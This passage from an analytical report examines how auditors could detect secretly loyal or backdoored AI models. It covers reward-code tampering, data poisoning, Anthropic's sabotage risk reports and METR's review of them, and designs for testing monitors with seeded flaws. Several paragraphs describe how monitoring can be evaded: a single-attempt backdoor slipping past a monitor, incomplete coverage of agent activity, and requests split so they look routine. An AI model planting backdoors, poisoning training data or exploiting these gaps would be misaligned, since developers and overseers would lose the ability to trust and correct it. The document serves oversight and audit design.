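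Banerjee and Aarne's report excludes bugs in training infrastructure, and they don't know how to test the poisoning of public data, because later training might remove the effect. A company could test some of what is missing by having the second team submit changes to a replica of the company's reward code and counting how many the normal reviewers approve. With one or two companies and a few attempts each, this test could show that an attack is possible, but not precisely how often attacks succeed. If the results are classified, customers can't use them to compare companies.

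The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, raises a different objection in *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*. It agrees that government agencies have good reason to look for models that favour an AI company or a foreign state, but argues that the executive branch has no such reason to look for models that secretly favour the executive branch. FAI's *Conflict of Interest* adds that a company might introduce such a bias unasked, hoping for faster approval or a better chance at a contract. It suggests that Congress set up an independent technical team with legal authority to test the models that government offices use.

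That would answer the objection about motive, though a model-testing team might not see the training code. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a $250 million pilot that would examine earlier stages of development, with red-team tests of how leading companies select their data and train their models afterwards.

### Does the defender have the advantage?

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) gives five arguments that a secret loyalty should be easier to defend against than bad goals a model has developed by accident.

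The defender might be able to copy the attacker's method, study the traces it leaves in a model and search for them elsewhere. The attacker will probably need an AI research agent for the technical work, so the instructions to that agent should appear in chat logs. A loyalty planted in one company's model is unlikely to exist in its competitors' models, so those models can check the suspect model's work. Catching a culprit may remove that person for good, while accidental misalignment can come back in the next training run. The list of people a model might secretly serve is short. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority names, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training systems.

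The short list is the most practical of these for auditors, who can run the same test for each name. They could give the model the same damaging evidence about 25 different leaders and check whether it treats one of them more leniently. This wouldn't help if the model were loyal to a cause or an organisation that nobody thought to include, or if the sabotage only made the model worse, since there may then be no beneficiary to name.

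The argument about chat logs is weaker. An engineer who can edit reward code may not need an agent's help, and one who does need help could use another company's model or split the work into requests that look routine. Banerjee also notes that senior executives, who are among the people he worries about most, can bypass monitoring.

Comparing models from different companies requires several good ones, and Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull ahead. Companies also share software, so a corrupted version of a library such as PyTorch could reach several of them at once, and their models might then agree because they share the same fault. Removing the culprit requires identifying them, which is hard when the edit came from a stolen account. Banerjee also accepts that a foreign intelligence service can try again after losing one agent.

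He calls his first reason a weak claim, and says he isn't confident that companies have the monitoring and logs that his other reasons require. His comparison is also only with accidental misalignment, so it doesn't show that a defender has an advantage over a skilled saboteur.

### What Anthropic's risk reports claim

Anthropic publishes reports that assess, among other things, whether its models might tamper with its code. Anthropic (2025) released a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and commissioned METR to review it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers the whole company and concentrates on Opus 4.6. Its chapter on sabotage defines sabotage as something an AI model does, so the definition excludes an engineer altering reward code.

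The chapter considers eight ways a model could cause serious harm. Two of them directly involve tampering: planting code backdoors that would help a future misaligned model, and poisoning the training data of future models. The company rated the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". By August it had raised the rating to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

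In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 had no consistent dangerous goals, that it could not have deceived the tests that established this, and that it was not yet capable enough to carry out complicated plans unnoticed. Its report also lists automatic monitoring of Claude Code sessions and pull requests as a safeguard. Most of the argument is about the model, so it gives reasons to trust the model that wrote the code but does not establish what the code contains, which is what an audit would check.

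Anthropic also says its conclusion would weaken if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight. It would then consider serious sabotage "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and on how closely people monitored them. Opus 4.6 was already working in some settings without a human operator. Anthropic also acknowledged a weakness in its tests, saying in a passage quoted by NDTV (2026) that it expected backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

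thezvi, who found the August report unusually candid, doubts several of its arguments. One is that a model would have to think about a harmful plan so often that monitoring would catch it at least once. Whether this holds depends on numbers. If monitoring catches 10% of attempts and a model makes 20 independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is about 88%. If the model needs only one attempt, as it might to plant a backdoor, the chance is 10%.

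He also objects to treating a list of eight dangers as complete. Evidence that the company is ready for those eight is only weak evidence that it is ready for one it did not foresee. Similarly, auditors may find the types of seeded flaw they have practised on and miss others, so the seeded flaws should include some types that are new to them.

The August report excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, according to thezvi, whereas the February chapter counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. Auditors would find the new boundary hard to apply because they can rarely infer intent from code.

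### What outside reviewers could check

METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, including text removed from the public version, and agreed with the company's assessment. METR had more access than most outsiders get, but it was judging a case Anthropic had written from evidence Anthropic had chosen, and it did not conduct its own search of the code.

METR also based part of its confidence on the model's first weeks of public use, which had passed without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't misbehave often, but very weak evidence against a backdoor meant to help a later model, since such a backdoor would cause no incident until the later model used it.

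Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a section on how external reviewers are chosen, what access they get and what they should cover. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review of the risk reports, but thezvi notes that it did not request one for the August report. ai.rud.is adds that the monitoring described in that report does not cover all use of agents, and that the public version omits specific weaknesses. There are good security reasons to omit them, but they are what a reviewer would most need to see.

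An outside reviewer could test the claims about tampering without reading the whole codebase. They could prepare a sealed list of seeded flaws, run the flaws through a copy of the pull-request monitor, and publish the hit and false-alarm rates. They could also pick 100 random changes from the official history, ask the company to show who wrote and approved each one, and check that the approved code matches the program that ran. Comparing the monitor's records with the cluster's own logs of agent activity would show what share of that activity the monitor covered. If the monitor caught 60% of the seeded flaws but covered only half of the agents' work, its overall chance of catching a similar flaw would be about 30%.
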